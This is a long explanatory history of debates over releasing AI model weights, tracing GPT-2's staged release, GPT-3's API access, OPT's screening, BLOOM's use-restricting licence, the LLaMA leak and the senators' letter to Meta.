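# How opinion on open-weight releases changed from GPT-2 to the Llama leak

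## GPT-2 and the decision to hold back weights (2019)

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. They can also change how the model behaves, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. People often call such models "open source", which strictly means a licence that permits any use. A developer that has published weights can delete the file from its own website, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

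*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described six levels of access that developers had used since 2018. A fully closed model never leaves the company. In a staged release, the developer publishes larger versions one after another and studies the effects in between. Hosted access lets people use the model through an interface such as a chat window, while API access lets outside programmers build on a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and cut it off. The last two levels are downloadable weights and a fully open release, which also includes the training data and code. A developer can also limit access to applicants it approves, though Solaiman thought this unreliable for anything downloadable because researchers share files. More openness lets outsiders audit a model and keeps power from concentrating in a few rich firms, but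 it gives the developer less control over misuse.

### The February announcement

The argument over how much of a model to release started with GPT-2, a text generator that the research lab OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a base model, meaning OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, without the later training that makes a chat assistant follow instructions and refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the usual unit for counting weights) and could write a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI published a paper, some code and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

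OpenAI said it withheld the weights because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and fill social media and inboxes with abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model and publish it. But it argued that withholding the weights could initially reduce the number of groups able to do this and give the field time to discuss publication norms, as biotechnology and computer security already had.

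In its February post, OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 and promised only to return to the subject in six months. In May, it announced a policy of staged release and began sharing the larger versions privately with research partners. By November, it had published all four versions.

| Release (2019) | Parameters | First announced as |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million |
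| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI put the changed figures down to an error in its original counts.

Many researchers reacted badly to OpenAI's decision to hold back the weights. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarized the complaints from academics who work on language, who said that the model was nothing special and that the secrecy was a way to get headlines. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, suggests a reason for the hostility. Progress in the field comes in small steps and researchers compete for credit, so a lab that warns about its own model seems to be boasting. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had become dangerous by beating the previous record on a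 Wikipedia benchmark by 0.8 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The gain on that benchmark was indeed small, but on LAMBADA, which tests prediction over long passages, OpenAI had cut the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6.

### The argument over release

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for releasing the model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He believed this was the first time an AI lab had refused to open its work on safety grounds, and he thought OpenAI had mistaken the kind of danger it faced. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which people cannot protect themselves from just by knowing about them, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few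 viewers knew this was possible. Photoshop later gave schoolchildren the same ability, and Zhang argued that society coped because everyone had heard of Photoshop.

Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to misuse, and pointed to a sample story whose unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He weakened this argument when he added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong samples, and that the raw output was much closer to the hand-picked stories than he had said. He also worried that science would suffer if other labs copied OpenAI's secrecy, because researchers cannot check results from a model they cannot run. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had named a release date.

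Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments in the American fight over net neutrality had been easy to spot because nearly all of them followed the same template, but a language model could write each one differently at almost no cost. Zelikman argued that awareness of fakes would be a poor defence against this. People mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so they can still communicate after learning to distrust pictures. If they learn to distrust words, they have to rely on verified identities, closed circles of people they trust, or posts too long for a machine to fake, and he saw drawbacks in all of these.

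Zelikman has the stronger argument on the narrow point. Zhang's remedy works when the harm is that somebody believes a false item, but it does little about volume, since a reader who knows that half the comments under an article are fake still can't tell which half. In practice, though, they disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zelikman expected an equivalent model to appear online within months anyway, and he conceded that the governments and corporations with most to gain could build their own. He valued withholding GPT-2 in large part as a rehearsal, a chance to settle expectations on a model whose release would not matter too much.

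How long OpenAI could keep others from having a model like GPT-2 depended on the cost of training one. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a rough estimate the day after the announcement. OpenAI had trained its previous model on eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters, so he assumed it would need eighty processors for a month. Renting ten eight-processor servers from Amazon at $7.34 an hour each would cost around $50,000, which he doubled to about $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to house them for about $20,000.

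On those numbers, withholding the weights gained at least a couple of months. Howard thought the delay was worthwhile, since security researchers also warn people before they publish the details of a flaw. But withholding also shut out small organisations, and it did nothing to stop a foreign government with $100,000 to spend on influencing another country's election. The only practical defence he could see against such a campaign was for many people to have the same tools. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should publish.

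### Two copies

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent a couple of hundred hours on it, using free computing time from Google that he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as a big entity hoarding information, and that the air of mystery made the project more attractive.

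By the next day Leahy was on a call with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, who went through the possible misuses in more detail than the February post had. Leahy softened but still leaned towards release. A second conversation, with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded him against it. The institute, based in Berkeley, is part of the AI safety community, a group of researchers and campaigners whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI.

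Shlegeris thought releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm. He was concerned about far more powerful systems, whose developers would need to be able to take their time without a rush to publish. OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to make that normal. Leahy agreed immediately because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm. He told Shevlane that the default in the field was still "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

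Leahy's copy of GPT-2 performed poorly. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he reported a LAMBADA perplexity of 109.47 against GPT-2's 8.63, and said he doubted the model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already released. He still withheld it, because somebody might use it as a head start on a better one and because publishing it would undercut what he had just argued. Setting this precedent meant giving up little, and it still took personal calls to one unusually open-minded student, which would be hard to repeat across every computer science department in the world. Leahy went on to help found EleutherAI, a group that published open models, and later came to oppose open release.

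On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI was withholding. On standard tests it was generally a little weaker than the original but better than the 774-million-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could manage this, an overwhelming number of other people could too. It also argued that defenders needed large language models because they were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

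They put the training cost at about $50,000, the same as Howard's first figure. But Google had given them computing time worth $500,000, according to Shevlane, and they trained ten versions, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could train one for under $10,000. Google's motive was partly commercial, since it rents out its own chips and wanted researchers to publish work that ran on them.

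Other groups split over whether to release their own models. Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model in September, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released the largest version of Grover, a generator they had built to study fake news. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs held back their bigger models in deference to OpenAI, although AI21 thought the fake-news risk was overblown. Shevlane calls staged release a partial success because it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something close to the full GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the original for nine months.

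### What the partner studies found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) collected what OpenAI and its partners had learned in the meantime. The most influential results came from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch. OpenAI used each of the three larger models to generate 300 news stories from the opening sentence of a New York Times report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A script removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked the best stories. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a credibility score out of 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter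 model and 6.91 for the full GPT-2.

Each of these models is roughly twice the size of the one before. The first doubling added 0.65 points, and the second added 0.19, which was not a statistically significant increase. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the largest model, since the 774-million-parameter model was already out and the larger one seemed to add little. People now call this an argument from marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

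The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI had set the baseline itself by releasing the 774-million model in August. The full GPT-2 scored 0.84 higher than the 355-million model, the largest OpenAI had published before then. If a developer compares each model only with its last release, small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. Some of the evidence also weighed against release. In an earlier Cornell study with hand-picked samples, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. In the same post that released the 774-million model, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

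In a test that bears more directly on the release of weights, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist). Each resulting model picked up the vocabulary of its sources and mostly kept to their line, although one right-wing output attacked Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. The researchers used keyword counts and topic clusters to show that the text sounded like the originals, but they had not yet tested whether it would persuade anyone.

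Detection also offered little reassurance. OpenAI built a classifier that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, but had said in August that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If the errors fall evenly on human and machine text, a site that screens a million human-written posts will wrongly flag 50,000 of them at 95% accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9%. OpenAI said the classifier was not good enough to use alone.

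OpenAI released the weights even though the work on fine-tuning and detection gave reasons for caution. The credibility scores contributed to the decision, and an OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the copies already in circulation did too.

### What "no misuse" could mean

OpenAI's other reason for release was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Some people there discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but most of them understood little of the technology, and nobody seemed to be writing any code. Much of the discussion had died down by mid-May.

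This record is consistent with several explanations. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The delay may have worked by keeping the model from people who might misuse it until they lost interest or their targets grew warier. Or capable groups may have misused it where OpenAI could not see them. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this last possibility, writing that state-backed groups are hard to monitor and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

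The delay probably deserves little credit for the lack of early misuse. Anyone could download a comparable model from late August and the original from November, so if limited access had been preventing misuse, it should have followed fairly soon. By Clark's later account, it mostly came much later, with much better models. The delay might still have helped people prepare, but that would leave almost no evidence. Hidden misuse by governments can't be ruled out, but withholding the weights would have done little to prevent it, since a government could train its own copy for Howard's figure of $100,000. Most likely, GPT-2 was too weak to be worth the trouble. If so, the critics were right about GPT-2, and the episode is a poor guide to what would happen with a stronger model.

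### Clark's second thoughts

Clark (2024) revisited the February list of misuses in *GPT-2 five years later*. By then he was at Anthropic, a rival developer he had helped found. He wrote that everything on the list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and that it had so far mattered less than he expected. The most disruptive use was probably low-grade content produced for money, which OpenAI had not listed. He thought the team had imagined an adversary much like itself, while in practice abuse grew with simple interfaces that anyone could use. He also regretted that OpenAI had made claims, such as the one about impersonation, without experiments to support them.

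Clark's documented change of mind extended well beyond GPT-2. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development or to make large open models harder and more expensive to deploy. He still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do, as OpenAI had urged in 2019.

Clark also suspected that the slow release had led to more replications than an ordinary release would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account of his motives fits that, as does the subtitle of the Brown students' post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". But other companies held models back because OpenAI had, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

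Clark's last argument was about price. He took a public estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019 and doubled it to be safe. He put the 2024 cost at $250, or $500 with the same doubling, and concluded that no one can control a technology that gets two hundred times cheaper in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, a blog note on Clark's essay, gave a lower figure of around $20 for a "GPT-2 class" model, but did not specify which of the four sizes he meant. These prices are for a fixed level of ability, though, and labs usually want to withhold their newest and most expensive models. Shevlane estimated that GPT-3, which OpenAI built next, took an order of magnitude more computation than GPT-2.

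## GPT-3 behind an API, and the open models that answered it (2020–2022)

OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages, but it did not release the weights of its successor, GPT-3. The largest version of GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) announced in June that customers could use the model through an API, and gave three reasons for not publishing it: selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work; the model was so large and expensive to run that few groups besides big companies could have used the weights; and OpenAI could respond to misuse by restricting or ending a customer's access.

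OpenAI reviewed each customer's product before launch, considering how risky it was, who would use it and how freely they could generate text on any subject. It promised to cut off access for customers who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing. Tens of thousands of academics applied for access to study the model, but OpenAI initially gave it to very few.

All three reasons favored an API over releasing the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each one counted. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to sell when it held that model back, but from 2020 the cautious choice also brought in money. The misuse argument is still sound, because an API gives a developer control that it would lose by publishing the weights. The cost argument is weaker. Small businesses that can't afford to run a model would want an API, but they lose nothing if the developer also publishes the weights.

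Other developers also became more closed. Solaiman compared language models by size and original release method, and found that limited or closed releases became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed open, while larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be closed. She suggested that powerful models may need more safeguards, but also noted that many of them came from large companies. Her comparison can't show whether safety concerns or commercial interests led to the closed releases, because the companies with the most to sell also built the biggest models.

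In 2022, Ben Cottier studied nine models similar to GPT-3 for the research group Rethink Priorities and found some evidence that the safety concerns were sincere. A former Google engineer told him that ethical worries were the most important reason Google had not released its LaMDA model, and that Google was wary of using such models even in its own products.

### EleutherAI's case for release

By 2021 EleutherAI, the volunteer group Connor Leahy had helped found, was building a model like GPT-3 to give away, and it defended the plan on safety grounds.

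EleutherAI's main argument for releasing its models was that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, requires the weights, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. The group thought the first AI able to transform the world might be little more than a larger version of the existing design, so it wanted researchers to understand such models before they became dangerous. Because GPT-3 had existed for about a year without catastrophe, the group was confident that models of that size would not end the world.

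EleutherAI was right that interpretability research needs the weights, since an API returns text and not the calculations behind it. But a lab can give researchers the weights without releasing them to everyone, as Meta would soon try to do. The year without catastrophe is also weak evidence about what people would do with an unrestricted copy, because OpenAI had been vetting customers throughout.

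EleutherAI also argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper. The paper showed that the method was simple and worked, so any well-funded group could repeat it, and several companies were already training large models. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause over 99% of the harm, and saw no way to keep the technology from them.

It gave no calculation for either figure, and later events support only part of the argument. Companies did catch up, but the largest model EleutherAI had released by early 2022 had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The first GPT-3-like model Cottier knew of whose weights outsiders could get was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. He estimated its computing cost at about $6 million, whereas the Brown students had estimated $50,000 for GPT-2. So withholding GPT-3 kept a downloadable equivalent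 from people without millions of dollars for about two years. Whether that prevented much harm depends on how many dangerous people lack that much money, and EleutherAI offered no evidence on this.

Finally, the group argued that withholding models does not protect against disinformation. It called the practice "security through obscurity", meaning that it hides a weakness without fixing it, and noted that troll farms were already cheap. Like Hugh Zhang in 2019, it compared language models to Photoshop, and it wanted researchers to develop countermeasures. The charge of obscurity doesn't fit GPT-3 very well, because OpenAI had published the method and was controlling access to the model. The point about troll farms is better, but it is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that models add to what already exists, and EleutherAI did not compare the cost of a language model with that of hired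 writers.

EleutherAI said, however, that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might do. Its argument therefore supports copying models that people already have experience with, but gives the developer of the newest model no reason to publish. The argument might even have justified OpenAI's decision in 2020, when GPT-3 was unprecedented. This is hard to tell, because EleutherAI did not say how big a jump would be too big, and its example was a model with a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3.

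### OPT and the screening of users

In May 2022 Meta announced OPT, a family of base models built to match GPT-3. Anyone could immediately download the versions with up to 30 billion parameters, and a 66-billion-parameter version followed. Meta gave the 175-billion-parameter model only to applicants it approved. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) invited requests from academics, government, civil society and industry research labs, and barred commercial use to help prevent misuse. The largest model could run on 16 graphics processors, which was feasible for a well-equipped university but not for most hobbyists.

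Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, argued that restricted access had kept researchers from working out why large models produce biased or toxic text. They wanted the whole research community to help define what counts as harm, and they wanted to save the energy other groups would use to train the same model again. They put OPT-175B's carbon emissions at 75 tons, or about double that including test runs and downtime, compared with an estimated 500 tons for GPT-3.

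The team also published its training logbook, a day-to-day record of what went wrong. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers swapped out more than 100 machines. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Developers usually leave such details out of their papers, though they would be useful to another team training a model of this size.

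OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on most standard tests, but it was more likely to produce toxic text and showed more stereotyping in most of the categories that Zhang and colleagues measured. They suspected that unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training data were responsible. They had left out known remedies because they wanted to replicate GPT-3, and they judged the technology "premature for commercial deployment". These problems were a good reason to screen users of the largest model, but Meta let anyone download the smaller ones, which were trained on the same data.

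By late July, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and given access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry labs. Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to people with publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. The rejection rate can't be calculated from these figures because Meta was still working through the queue and several people at one university may have applied separately.

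A gate like this can keep out a casual spammer, but it depends on every approved user keeping the weights private. Solaiman doubted that they would, but still thought gating put up a barrier. She also recorded that in 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before publishing the weights, which leaked within 12 days. Meta used OPT's access rules again for LLaMA in 2023.

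### BLOOM and the restriction of uses

In July 2022 an international collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM for anyone to download. The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 1,200 people registered for the project and hundreds contributed directly, using a French public supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues objected that only rich organisations could afford to build large models, which shut out most researchers and left most models focused on English.

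BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, which lets people share and alter a model but forbids certain uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) had proposed such licences as a legally enforceable complement to legislation. The BLOOM licence, dated 19 May (BigScience, 2022), lists thirteen forbidden uses. Some are malicious, such as exploiting children, harassing or impersonating people, and spreading falsehoods to harm them. Others are uses a respectable organisation might want, such as giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, or predicting who will commit a crime. Users must also say when text is machine-generated. Apart from a general ban on breaking the law, the list does not cover weapons or malicious software.

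BigScience could not watch what people did with their copies, so the licence relies on whoever passes the model on. Anyone who shares BLOOM, modifies it or offers it as an online service must put the same restrictions in their own terms and require their users to comply. Somebody could then take a violator to court. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict use remotely, but it had no obvious way to do that once the weights were on someone else's computer.

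It is unclear who could sue to enforce the license. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) examined a later version for general use, which BigScience described as almost the same. He imagined a company improving a BigScience model and a stranger using the result to harass him, and he could not tell whether he or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether only the company could. He thought a credible legal threat could deter people if they read the terms and someone could find them and hold them to account.

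A commentary in Fortune (2023) argued that people who ignore the law are unlikely to obey a licence. That is convincing for spammers and criminals, but less so for a hospital or a police force, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. Several of the restrictions seem to be meant for such users.

Some critics thought the licence forbade too much. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion page opened by BigScience member yjernite, a researcher objected to the rule about labelling machine-written text. He worked on hiding messages in ordinary-looking prose, a technique that could help people evade censorship but can't work if the text carries a label. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) acknowledged a more basic objection, that any list of forbidden uses contradicts the principles of open source.

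McDuff and colleagues favour these licences but found that tools for tracking whether people obey them were "severely lacking". *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models to the software projects that used those models. AI-specific licences, many of which restrict use, survived in only 0.4% of cases. Many of the projects that dropped the terms may have been harmless, since the study didn't measure forbidden uses. But BigScience was counting on developers to pass the restrictions on, and it seems they rarely do.

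The table compares how OpenAI, Meta and BigScience tried to limit misuse.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Approved customers and researchers | Approved researchers | Anyone |
| Main safeguard | Review and monitoring | Screening before download | List of forbidden uses |
| How the developer could stop a user | Cut off access | Legal action | Legal action |

Meta's screening probably protected better against anonymous abusers than BLOOM's open release did, at least until someone leaked the file. But it also let a company decide who counted as a researcher, and it favoured people with publications and institutional addresses. The undergraduate who copied GPT-2 in 2019 would have been at a disadvantage under Meta's screening, whereas BLOOM was open to him and to spammers alike. In practice, the cost of running such large models may have limited misuse more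 than either set of rules.

### What publication did for other developers

Cottier concluded that publishing the weights of OPT and BLOOM probably did little to speed up the leading labs. The weights came about two years after GPT-3, by which time Google and DeepMind already had better models. Shortages of computing power and skilled staff held those labs back. But he expected outsiders to benefit, and guessed that access to the weights would at least double the amount of relevant research.

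Published training details mattered more for replication. Developers nearly always disclosed their hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that they choose before training. Without them, a team has to run expensive trials to find good values. Cottier estimated that disclosure saved 8% (90% confidence range of 1% to 20%) of the computing cost of replicating a model like GPT-3, or about $440,000. He thought EleutherAI saved about two weeks by copying settings from the GPT-3 paper for its 20-billion-parameter model. If OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner.

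These are informed guesses with wide ranges, but they give some support to EleutherAI's position. The GPT-3 paper helped imitators, and the weights would have been of limited use to a company training its own model. The estimates don't cover misuse, though, such as by spammers, who can use a finished model but not hyperparameters.

### Cottier's forecasts and the gap in 2026

Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading language model developers would be more closed, on average, in each following year than they were in 2022. His forecast was roughly right about weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026, as available only through an API. OpenAI and Google have published weights for other models, such as gpt-oss and Gemma, but not for their flagships. Access has widened in another sense, because Google now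 sells access to Gemini, whereas in 2022 it had not released LaMDA or its successor PaLM.

Cottier also expected rivals to keep releasing open models for at least five years. He gave a 70% chance that some developer willing to share its models would keep up with the best, which he defined as matching them within a year. The releases did continue, and the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists major open-weight models in every year from 2023 to 2026. Cottier had suggested Meta as a company that might keep up, but since 2025 most of the models on the timeline have come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

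Whether open models kept up with closed ones in the early years depends on the test. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that open models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, a lag of 16 months. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the same Llama model only 71 days behind the best closed model of equal ability.

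Raschka measures an open model's lag by looking back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked only at hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, another 2026 analysis, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

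All of these are within Cottier's one-year limit, so his five-year forecast has held so far, with one year left. They compare only models the public can use, and the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

EleutherAI's case for release is also weaker when an open model quickly follows a closed one of equal ability. When the group argued that copying GPT-3 was safe, it could point to about a year of experience with the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after the first closed model of equal ability, which leaves much less time to find out what such a model can do.

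## The LLaMA leak, the senators' letter and Llama 2 (2023)

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company would decide case by case whether to approve researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a licence that barred commercial use. These terms were nearly the same as OPT's, but officially stricter, because Meta had let anyone download OPT's smaller versions and now screened applicants for every size of LLaMA. *Introducing LLaMA* also repeated Meta's argument that restricted access had held back research on bias and toxicity. The Guardian's *Will Meta's massive leak democratise AI* (2023) mentioned complaints that approvals favoured Western applicants.

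### The leak

Earlier that month, Solaiman had warned that restricting access to downloadable systems is "unreliable as a technical mechanism". On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. The link used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to take down. An engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's official version told The Verge that they matched.

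Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who had helped start EleutherAI, noticed that the leaker had accidentally left a personal download link from Meta among the files. He publicised it, and Meta shut it off within about two hours. Ninety minutes later he had put a full copy on another company's servers. He guessed, in an interview transcript posted under his username (shawwn, 2023), that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person from the link.

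Meta sent takedown requests on copyright grounds, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but said the release still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up open research.

### Why this leak mattered

Anyone could already download BLOOM, but few people owned the hardware to run it. LLaMA was much smaller for its quality. Meta trained the two larger versions on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, with about a thirteenth of the parameters.

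Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint on using the largest version of LLaMA. Within days, hardware became less of a constraint for the smaller versions. On 10 March a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, a program that stores each weight in four bits. Developers usually use sixteen bits, so the version with 13 billion weights would take up 26 gigabytes. The four-bit file was just under 8 gigabytes. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running this version on his own laptop, which he had expected to be years away. Other people got the smallest version working on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, although the Pi took about ten seconds per token.

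OpenAI had launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and many people now wanted something like it that they could control. LLaMA did not yet meet that demand because it was a base model, and Presser found that the default settings in Meta's code made it repeat itself. On 6 March he guessed that somebody would turn it into a personal ChatGPT within a year or so. A week later, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. It was much rougher than ChatGPT, but it showed how quickly outsiders could build on the weights. Vicuna and other derivatives followed that spring.

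### The dispute over misuse

After the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release a terrible idea. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the more widely people distribute models whose abilities are unknown, the more they are "rolling the dice" on somebody discovering a dangerous ability. A year later, he wrote in an essay that he increasingly disagreed with making open models harder to deploy.

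Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution made a narrower complaint in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. He said the leak had produced the worst outcome, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. His point can support opposite policies. If restricted access fails in this way, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers, or release them to everyone so that honest users have what malicious ones already have.

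In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) doubted that a wave of disinformation was coming. Models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, had been available for years, and apart from one research study they knew of no documented malicious use. They thought malicious use was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, since people had noticed plenty of non-malicious misuse, including students cheating and a science fiction magazine being swamped with machine-written stories. They also argued that lies were already cheap to produce, so making them cheaper would not help a propagandist much.

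They extended the argument to spam, citing a paper which claimed that scammers deliberately make their emails implausible so that only the most gullible people reply. They later added a correction after Jenna Burrell, who had done years of fieldwork on internet use in Africa, pointed out that field evidence didn't support the paper and that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. The correction weakens their argument about spam but doesn't affect the one about disinformation.

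Narayanan and Kapoor also proposed that if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months, people should rethink the risk. The test is fair only if someone is looking for such use. A colleague, Matt Salganik, asked whether malicious users might be harder to catch than students. They replied that tools for detecting machine-written text work fairly well on large collections, even if they often misjudge a single item. But the platforms would have to run those tools and publish the results, as Narayanan and Kapoor were asking them to do. They took no position on whether developers should release weights, and they thought the biggest threat was probably personalised conversation, not cheaper messages.

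Presser recalled in his notes to the download that people had called the full GPT-2 dangerous in 2019, and that four years later nobody cared about it. He doubted that LLaMA would do widespread harm either, but he accepted that AI might become dangerous enough within ten years that random people should not experiment with it. Biderman was concerned about trust, and said that if people ignore the terms on which one company shares its work, other companies will find it harder to share theirs.

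### The letter of 6 June

Three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently testified.

The senators acknowledged that open access can help a wider community find and fix weaknesses, that full access to a model allows research that closed systems such as GPT-4 make difficult, and that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle competition. But they complained that Meta had released LLaMA with little thought about what would happen if it spread. They said the company "should have known" that it would spread, and that its paper and model card contained little about abuse beyond measurements of bias. They also argued that a developer can update and control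 a centralized model when people abuse it, whereas a released model stays available to criminals permanently.

The senators asked Meta to answer nine questions by 15 June. Several were about what risk assessments Meta had made, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and what it had done since the leak to track misuse. Others were about policy, including whether Meta had considered an API and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to release. The last two were about Meta's use of its customers' personal data.

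The senators were right that Meta could have foreseen the leak. If Meta sends a file to 1,000 people, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. With 3,000 people it is 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought thousands of people had access to LLaMA. In Meta's defence, it had shared OPT-175B under similar rules since May 2022, and Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak. But LLaMA was far more tempting to leak, because it was smaller than OPT-175B and of similar or better quality, while few people could have run a stolen copy of OPT-175B.

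The complaint about documentation also holds up fairly well. In 2019 OpenAI had at least published a list of ways people might misuse GPT-2, a much weaker model.

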